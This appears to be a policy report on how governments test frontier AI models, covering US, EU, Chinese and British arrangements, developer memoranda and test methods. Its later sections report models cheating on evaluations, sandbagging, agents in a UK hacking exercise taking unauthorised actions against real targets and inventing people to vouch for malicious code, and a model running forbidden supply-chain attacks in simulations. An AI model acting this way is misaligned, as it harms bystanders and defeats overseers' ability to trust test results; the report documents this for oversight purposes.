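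There is a good case for having the NSA test models, at least for hacking ability. The agency knows from its own hacking operations which skills a serious attacker lacks and which targets are weak. It already has cleared staff and secure computers, which CAISI would need years and a far larger budget to match. It is also hard for a developer to train on a classified benchmark, whether by accident or on purpose. The role is less new than some lawyers' commentary implies. In his 2024 national security memorandum, Biden had already directed the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, in coordination with the AI Safety Institute. The 2026 order added the power to designate models and left the civilian institute with a minor role.

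These arguments support having the NSA run the tests more than they support making it the only judge of the results. The agency has its own interest in the outcome, because designating a model triggers the government's early access to it, and the NSA could use a model that is good at hacking in its own operations. An NSA director could designate models more readily for that reason, even in good faith. Having a second cleared team repeat a sample of the tests would be an inexpensive check on this, and the team could come from CAISI or a national laboratory as easily as from a defence contractor.

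The choice of testing body also affects American AI exports. Ropes & Gray expects that developers outside the United States may hesitate to submit models to an American signals intelligence agency, and that their own governments may object. Foreign customers of American companies could have similar doubts about a product to which the NSA has had exclusive access for a month. A certificate from a standards laboratory would probably be accepted more readily abroad.

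### Voluntary or compulsory

A voluntary scheme can start quickly, and developers may be more candid with testers who cannot fine them. But any company can stay out. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in the 2026 order, along with too narrow a definition of covered models. Ropes & Gray thinks that voluntary schemes tend to become an expected standard once most of an industry joins, so companies that stay out face informal pressure and damage to their reputations.

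Compulsion takes several forms, and few of them amount to a government examining every model before release.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, along with their security measures and the results of their own red-team tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order gave officials early warning of new models, which served both safety and security. Developers had to file some paperwork, but the order didn't delay their releases. However, officials had to rely on the companies' accounts of their own tests, and the order gave them no power to stop a release. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. The reporting requirement ended when Trump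 revoked the order.

*The EU's evaluation powers.* The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If the developer's documents don't show that it has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

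These powers serve safety assurance better than anything in the American order, but they are mainly for investigating developers. The Act does not require every model to pass an official test before it goes on sale. It deliberately leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model sold to the public is still covered, even if its developer builds an exempt version solely for an army. The AI Office also has no intelligence service to inform it of what hostile groups are trying to do.

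The EU's published threshold helps industry because developers can work out whether it applies to them. The American benchmark is secret but measures something closer to the danger. The EU threshold relies on training compute, which is a rough guide to what a model can do and gets rougher as developers learn to build capable models with less of it.

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company assesses the service itself or hires someone to do it. Officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then review the file and try the service themselves. In practice, filing works much like a licence, because a service cannot properly launch until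 filing is complete.

The technical standard for these assessments calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It covers discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, but lists political content first. The regime therefore mainly protects security as the state defines it, with some consumer protection, and does little to assess whether a model could run a cyberattack by itself. It is also less strict with developers than its reputation suggests. The measures do not apply to research or to services that the public in China cannot use, so a company can build and test a dangerous model privately without filing anything. Biden's order lacked force, but under it officials would have learned that such a model existed.

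### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no law requiring federal tests of frontier models when Americans voted in November 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Democrats won control of both chambers in the elections, and the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

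The least controversial proposal would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved one version unanimously in June, and Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have sponsored a Senate bill that would also direct the centre to develop voluntary testing standards. A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish or redirect CAISI by announcement alone. It would not give the centre power to make companies submit models for testing, so the balance between safety, national security and competitiveness would change little.

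Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Democratic support. It comes from a larger draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would require developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which appeals to industry but is a loss for those who trust California more than Congress to regulate AI. The bill would improve safety assurance mostly through private auditors, with little use of the government's secret knowledge.

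Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they told congressional leaders in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Their bill would place the programme in the Energy Department, bar developers from releasing an advanced model without complying, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would do more for safety assurance than any of the other bills. It would also help national security, since the Energy Department already guards nuclear secrets and runs laboratories that can handle them. Developers would face delays if the department could not test models as fast as they produced them.

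A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. It would bring back the concern with unfair treatment that American testers dropped in 2025.

Cantwell, who could return to the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October but no bill. Under these, NIST would write the standards, government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. The committee aide said penalties were still to be negotiated and could be civil or criminal. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

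The election makes a compulsory scheme more likely, though still not likely soon. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Trump, who in September dismissed talk of AI taking over the world as a hoax, could veto any bill that passed. If every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also have not settled how to organise the work. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

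Not all large developers oppose mandatory testing. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Just Security attributes such support to self-interest, arguing that testing requirements can give leading companies the legitimacy of state approval and keep smaller competitors out. The FRONTIER Act's tiers address this concern by sparing small developers the heaviest duties, but they also risk letting a small company with a very capable model escape the tests it most needs.

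Congress can use its investigative powers sooner than it can pass a law. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts questions about how companies test models before release and how CAISI's changes of leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. Older regulators can also compel companies to hand over documents, whereas CAISI can only ask for them. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents.

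### Captured, starved or bypassed

A testing body is captured when it serves the companies it examines. Friendly relations with developers are weak evidence of capture, because testers need developers' help to run a model at all. A better sign is who writes the rules. Under the 2026 order, agencies design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", and Just Security notes that the order mentions no other group. That leaves no one to represent the hospitals that might need early access or the public that might be harmed. Another sign would be a list of trusted partners that followed political friendships more closely than need. WilmerHale expects Congress to look into AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. Published criteria for choosing partners would make favouritism easier to spot. A record of findings that had embarrassed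 a domestic company or delayed its product would also help, because a body that has tested dozens of models without any such finding has either been lucky or been holding back.

A shortage of resources is easier to measure. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew that proposal. Outsiders could judge whether CAISI had enough resources by comparing the number of frontier models released in a year with the number it finished testing before release. A body that is short of staff will test fewer models, test them after release,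 or rely on the developer's own figures, and an announcement of a completed evaluation may not reveal which of these it did.

A well-funded body can still be bypassed if the important decisions are made elsewhere. CAISI shows some signs of this. NIST has no named role in designating covered models, and CAISI's public reports have stopped. In October 2026 Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its vice chairs come from the Defense Department, the government's personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission. None comes from the Commerce Department. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. If the assessment draws on CAISI's tests, the centre still has some influence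 on the government's thinking. If Clayton's staff have commissioned their own tests or relied on what companies told them, CAISI's agreements with developers matter much less than they appear to.

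## Writing the agreement with a developer

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute cannot compel access to a model, so they negotiate it with each developer. The two sides usually record their plans in a *memorandum of understanding*, a written statement, usually not legally binding, of what each intends to do. NIST announced CAISI's agreements in short press releases that leave out most of the terms. The British government publishes whole memoranda, but these cover much more than testing, and they mention the institute's existing partnerships with developers without explaining how they work.

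### The terms, and how many are public

| Term | US agreements, August 2024 | US agreements, May 2026 | UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Memoranda of understanding | Updated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic; "agreements" with the others | Voluntary and not legally binding |
| Which models, and when | "Major new models", before and after release | Models before and after release | "Priority technical access" to frontier models; no timing |
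| Safeguards on or off | Not stated | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove them | Not stated |
| Confidentiality and intellectual property | Not stated | Testing in classified settings; ownership not stated | Privacy law applies to shared data; nothing on trade secrets or ownership |
| Feedback to the developer | Possible safety improvements | Voluntary product improvements | Technical information exchange |
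| Publication of test results | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duration and exit | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months; no exit procedure |
| Tester's objection to a release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The 2024 wording is unclear about what counts as a major model. Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model that breaks into simulated networks, later gives it a tool for running programs unattended. The company could reasonably call this an update, but it might matter more to a tester than an entirely new model. NIST also didn't mention a minimum notice period, so a company that delivered Kestrel the evening before launch would still have given access "prior to" release.

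The word "frequently" suggests that removing safeguards for testers is customary, so a developer could choose not to do it. A tester who got Kestrel only with its safeguards on would probably underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The British phrase "priority technical access" is even vaguer. It could mean an early login or a version without safeguards whose written reasoning the testers can read.

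Each side also has secrets to protect. The developer wants to keep its methods and launch dates from competitors, and the testers want to keep their questions out of the developer's training data. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and OpenAI's memorandum with Britain mentions helping to "deepen knowledge across government". A careful developer would ask which agencies will see its information and whether they can use it for something else, such as an enforcement case, because the public terms do not specify either.

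Software may solve part of this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between the centre and a non-profit that builds tools for computing across organisations. (A CRADA is a contract that American federal laboratories use for joint research.) With such tools, a tester could in principle put secret questions to a secret model without either side handing over its material.

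Feedback has the best record of these terms. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of security improvements they made after CAISI and the British institute tested their systems.

There is no public record of what happens when a tester objects to a release. A modest clause would require the developer to respond in writing to a serious finding before launch. A stronger clause would delay the launch by a fixed number of days. A company with close rivals would probably refuse the stronger clause unless those rivals had signed it too.

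### How the American terms changed

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute said its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic built on President Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments that developers had made to his administration. The parties were to research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would prepare feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both memoranda, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". That month NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and listed understanding "the state of international AI competition" among their purposes. It also said CAISI had drafted them to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. The announcement does not mention the British institute or use the word "safety".

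At least one developer had competition in mind from the start. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the 2024 agreement, he wrote that testing should happen at the national level and that the "US needs to continue to lead!", as SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported. In 2026, the government began listing knowledge of the AI race with other countries as a purpose of its agreements. Officials can use the same hacking scores to judge how dangerous a model is and to compare American models with foreign ones. An official tracking the race would welcome a high score for an American model, while one worried about misuse would see a reason to check its safeguards.

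For testers, several of the 2026 terms are improvements. More companies take part, and the agreements support classified testing, which the 2024 announcement did not mention. The stated scope is narrower, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with CAISI on "safety, security, and robustness risks", including tests that probe for unexpected behaviour. Such tests would cover a model that breaks into systems without being told to, a case NIST's summary does not mention.

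Microsoft also describes developing the evaluation methods with the government, including shared datasets. Testers gain from the company's knowledge of how its products fail in use. However, a developer that helps write a test knows what is in it, so CAISI would need to hold back some questions to judge Microsoft's models with the same methods.

### The British memoranda, clause by clause

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the parent of the AI Security Institute, has signed a series of memoranda with AI companies. Most have "AI opportunities" in the title, and several of the companies have no frontier model to test. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), signed with the chipmaker, concerns the use of AI in telecommunications networks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and ElevenLabs on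 AI opportunities* (2026), signed in June, is with a company known for synthetic voices. The memoranda serve industrial policy, and some also cover AI security.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has four sections. The first describes AI's economic and social potential. In the second, the parties plan to spread OpenAI's models through government and business, and in the third they discuss data centres and other infrastructure. Only the fourth concerns risk, and in it the parties agree to improve their understanding of "capabilities and security risks" and to reduce those risks. This "may include" joint safety research and a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, but OpenAI does not promise to let anyone test a model.

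Google DeepMind made a firmer commitment five months later. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has three sections, on public services, science and security. The company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", do joint research with it, and exchange information on signs that AI progress is speeding up. It will also explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments, try to develop another based on England's school curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. The memorandum lists nothing in return for these further commitments. It runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the party to the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

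Two earlier texts contain less about testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has a single clause continuing the company's existing research with the institute. Its other clauses cover online public services, science, supply chains, start-ups and data on how people use AI at work. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section on AI security and another on defence. Cohere, a Canadian developer, promises its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship programmes, but the collaboration only "may include" work with the institute.

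Only a small share of the clauses are aimed at testing. The count below includes each bullet point that describes something the parties will or may do. The Google DeepMind text has no bullet points, so the count includes each sentence about a particular activity instead. The count excludes preambles, general statements of intent and legal terms.

| Developer and date | Growth, adoption and science | Understanding or reducing AI's risks | Defence and cyber-defence | Model access for testers |
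|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 6 | 1 | 0 | None promised |
| Cohere, June 2025 | 5 | 3 | 2 | None promised |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | 5 | 2 | 0 | None promised |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 8 | 2 | 1 | "Priority technical access" |
| Total | 24 | 8 | 3 | |

About two-thirds of the 35 clauses promote industry, and fewer than a quarter concern AI's risks. Some clauses could be classified differently. Anthropic's clause on securing the AI supply chain is counted here as growth but could be national security, and one of Cohere's security clauses is partly about speeding up science. Moving either would change the totals by one. The eight clauses on risk are hard to divide between safety assurance and national security, because the parties mostly wrote about "capabilities and risks" without saying who the knowledge was for.

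A count treats every clause as equal, but Google DeepMind's half-sentence on model access is worth more to a tester than several clauses about exploring research. Much of the growth material is as tentative as the security material, and OpenAI (2025) called its own undertakings "non-binding commitments to explore" various projects. The AI Security Institute also has separate arrangements with developers. On the day the department published its Google DeepMind memorandum, the institute announced its own research memorandum with the company in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The research memorandum provides for shared data, joint publications, and work on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

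The AI Security Institute's agreement with Microsoft seems to have no growth clauses. *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the institute's announcement, summarizes the agreement in a few sentences but doesn't include its text. The partners will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. The company and the government either kept their commercial business out of the agreement or left it out of the summary.

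### Does bundling buy access?

A British minister who wants to test American models has no law to invoke, so they need something to offer. A package of public-sector work, data centre sites and scientific partnerships could give a developer's leaders a reason to keep the government happy. It also gets their attention, since Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed their companies' memoranda themselves, which they might not have done for a document about test schedules. If the department can add a line on model access to a deal that a company already wants, it gets the access while conceding little extra.

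The order of events gives this argument little support. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023, two years before its growth memorandum. The institute published its joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 seven months before OpenAI signed its memorandum. Bundling cannot explain access that developers were already giving. It might still have made the access earlier or deeper, and the word "priority" suggests it may have. Checking this would require a record, from before and after the memoranda, of how many days before each release the institute received the model and which safeguards had been removed. Neither the companies nor the institute has published one.

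In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could have it. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. British testers were reportedly not going to get those models before launch either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official, whose explanation began "Because they're American companies", said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

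Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed growth memoranda with Britain. Anthropic apparently still complied with the White House, and OpenAI declined to comment. Neither company had to withdraw from its memorandum, because neither had made a binding promise, and the published texts contained no promise of access at all. Google's promise of "priority technical access" would have been slightly better grounds for a complaint, but a Californian company is unlikely to keep a non-binding promise if its own government asks it not to.

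The two governments had also linked testing to trade in their technology pact of September 2025, but that didn't prevent the request either. The pact, which the White House published as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, lists cooperation between CAISI and the British institute alongside promoting AI exports and adoption.

The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. The commercial ties may have helped to end the interruption. OpenAI counts Britain among its three largest markets for paying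 subscribers, and both companies had reasons to want the dispute over. But nobody involved has publicly explained the reversal, so it is weak evidence on whether those ties mattered.

Although seventeen days is a short time in diplomacy, it matters for testing because a developer can release a model and sign up customers in that time. A future memorandum could reduce the damage without trying to override the American government. The developer could agree to tell the institute promptly when it is withholding a model and at whose request, so that the institute would at least know what it had not seen. The developer could also agree to hand the model over as soon as it is free to.

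Testers' expertise may be a better inducement to developers than growth. Microsoft says it needs governments for this work because they have national security expertise that it lacks, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A developer that values this service would want testing with or without a data centre, and would lose the service by withdrawing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to help build up British companies that test AI, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would make the institute less dependent on early access, but it would create a similar difficulty by giving a safety tester an interest in the sales of a domestic industry.

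### Does bundling soften the tests?

The objection to bundling is that the tester's department comes to need the company more than the company needs it. When Peter Kyle signed the OpenAI memorandum as technology secretary, he said it would bring high-paid jobs and investment in infrastructure. Google had committed £5 billion to Britain earlier in the year it signed its own agreement. Suppose the institute finds a serious flaw in Kestrel a week before the minister is due to open its developer's new laboratory. Even if the minister never asks for the finding to be suppressed, a director who knows about the opening might decide that the result needs another fortnight's checking.

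In *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Kahn (2025) asked Google DeepMind how the institute could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, a director there, didn't answer directly. He said that the research agreement was separate from the company's other dealings with the institute, that it concerned future questions more than present models, and that no money would change hands. He also said the researchers would publish their results for anyone to review.

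Publication helps protect the joint research, but it does not extend to the tests of Google's current products, where the conflict lies. The absence of payment helps less than it seems, because Google DeepMind is sharing proprietary models and data that researchers cannot get elsewhere and need for papers that advance their careers. The people who test a model may not be the ones who write those papers, and a rule keeping the two groups apart would be worth including in the agreement. Neither the company nor the institute has mentioned such a rule.

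The memoranda address conflicts of interest only in procurement. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts end by stating, awkwardly, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which could mean that signing will not count against the company. The Google DeepMind text states more clearly that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process, and that the parties do not intend to create an organisational conflict of interest in relation to procurement. The memoranda contain no equivalent sentence about test results. The disclaimers also do not prevent one deal from leading to another. The department later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website, and Anthropic described that work as building on its memorandum.

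The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic follows the British agreement in combining safety research with other subjects, including energy supply and start-ups. Its disclaimer is better than the British one. It rules out preferential treatment in "procurement processes, grant programs, or regulatory decisions". The mention of regulatory decisions comes closer to the problem, but it would not cover a voluntary safety test, which is not a regulatory decision.

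There is no public evidence that the institute has suppressed or softened a finding to please a company, and there is some evidence that it discloses facts that are awkward for its partners. It has reported getting past every system's protections, and it published its findings on Mythos Preview's hacking ability 14 months after Anthropic signed. When access stopped in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's new model.

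This evidence has limits. A developer can advertise a model's hacking ability as a sign of its power, and disclosing a flaw the company has already fixed does it little harm. A minister would be most tempted to set aside a finding that should delay a valuable product. Outsiders would learn of such a finding only if somebody published it, and the memoranda do not require publication.

The government could reduce the suspicion by separating the documents. The institute would sign the testing terms with a developer, a different minister would sign any deal on investment or public services, and each document would state that neither depends on the other. A company might then feel less obliged to cooperate with the testers. But the institute had access to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models before either company signed a growth deal, and it reached its agreement with Microsoft without any growth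 terms, so separation would probably reduce cooperation only slightly.

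## Running the tests and reading the results

When a developer agrees to a government test, the testers receive a model they have never used and have a few days or weeks to draw out its best performance and interpret the scores. CAISI has published little about its tests of American models, so most of what outsiders know comes from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 shows most of the steps.

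### From delivery to report

The developer usually supplies a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved at one stage of its development, so a test result can be out of date within weeks if a newer checkpoint performs better. The institute's first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that includes industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part. A newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

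The institute has not said how long it had Mythos Preview before publishing. METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, is more open about its terms. It had access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, for 10 business days and could read the model's written reasoning (METR, 2026). It ran only a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The American executive order would give government testers 30 days, or about twice as many working days as METR had. That is still too short to build new tests for a model that passes the old ones, so testers have to prepare them before the model arrives.

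The British institute runs models inside virtual machines for hacking tests. These are simulated computers that it isolates from its other systems. CAISI can also test in classified settings, which it needs when the questions themselves would be useful to an attacker, but fewer people can work on a classified test or check it afterwards.

Testers next choose the tasks. In a *capture-the-flag* task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. These tasks are easy to run in large numbers, but each covers a single skill. A *cyber range*, such as The Last Ones, is a simulated network in which the model must link dozens of steps. Ranges are closer to a real attack but much harder to build. In May 2026 the institute had only two, too few to estimate trends.

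Testers then try to get the model to do its best, which they call *elicitation*. They turn off the safeguards, give the model suitable tools and let it work for a long time. They measure its working time in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. To track trends, the institute caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, because without that cap the newest models succeed so often that the trend becomes impossible to calculate. Both choices are reasonable, but an official preparing for an attack needs the higher limit, though a foreign intelligence service might use even more tokens.

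To give its scores a point of comparison, the institute also timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It could then measure a model's ability by the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the figure had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is unclear by how much, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

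When a model succeeds at a test, testers have to check that it didn't cheat. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models searching the internet for answers or attacking the testing software. The Decoder reports that over 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. Staff therefore read the transcripts by hand for every evaluation the institute publishes. This is slow, and a shorter testing period leaves less time for it.

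A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The institute has run a staged exercise comparing ten ways to detect it. Because cheating raises a model's score and sandbagging lowers it, an official who knows only the score cannot tell whether to adjust it up or down.

Until December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported its test results mainly to government departments and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

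### When the test does harm

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test machine in an unusual way. They found that AI agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet, and they shut the exercise down within about an hour. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

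In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A project maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

The testers had made this possible by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters. They did so because a real attacker would have internet access and might get round the filters. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made it appear that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved with correct instructions. The institute conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

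The accident shows that the aims conflict even before a test produces a result. National security testing has to be realistic to measure the model's full ability, and that realism puts bystanders at risk. In August Anthropic concluded that its own incidents and the British one reflected weak operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This was a harsher judgement than the one it had made of its own cases in July.

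Misbehaviour was also far more common in the British exercise than in Anthropic's records, where six of 141,006 runs had gone wrong. The models, tasks and internet access all differed, so officials cannot assume that a rate found in one set-up applies to another.

The institute soon designed a test based on the accident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the testers gave it hacking exercises in which other language models simulated everything it could reach. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It carried out supply-chain attacks, which go through software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The simulated attacks put nobody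 at risk. The weakness of this method is that a model may notice that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently in real ones.

The institute measured this behaviour without a change to its mandate, which suggests that a testing body with some freedom over its methods can test for some of the risks that a narrow list leaves out.

### The hacking results of 2026

By autumn the institute needed a harder range, so it built Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. The designers set up a company network with stronger security, reviewed it for weaknesses and left no deliberate way in, unlike the builders of The Last Ones, who had planted a route for the attacker to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models could find and exploit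 a path by themselves.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute included for comparison, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

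| Model | Simulated network | Complete successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
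| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

In eight months the best result went from three successes on a weakly defended network to a perfect record on a better-defended one. The Zero Energy result should be read with caution because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

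The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because those models were far weaker than current ones.

### What ten attempts can show

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be well above or below 30%, because chance has a large effect on so few attempts. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time.

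One standard method for a count of successes finds each end of the interval separately. A model with a true success rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, so lower rates fit the result poorly. A model with a true rate of 65.2% would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time, so higher rates also fit poorly. The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, which means that either a model that nearly always fails or one that usually succeeds could produce this score.

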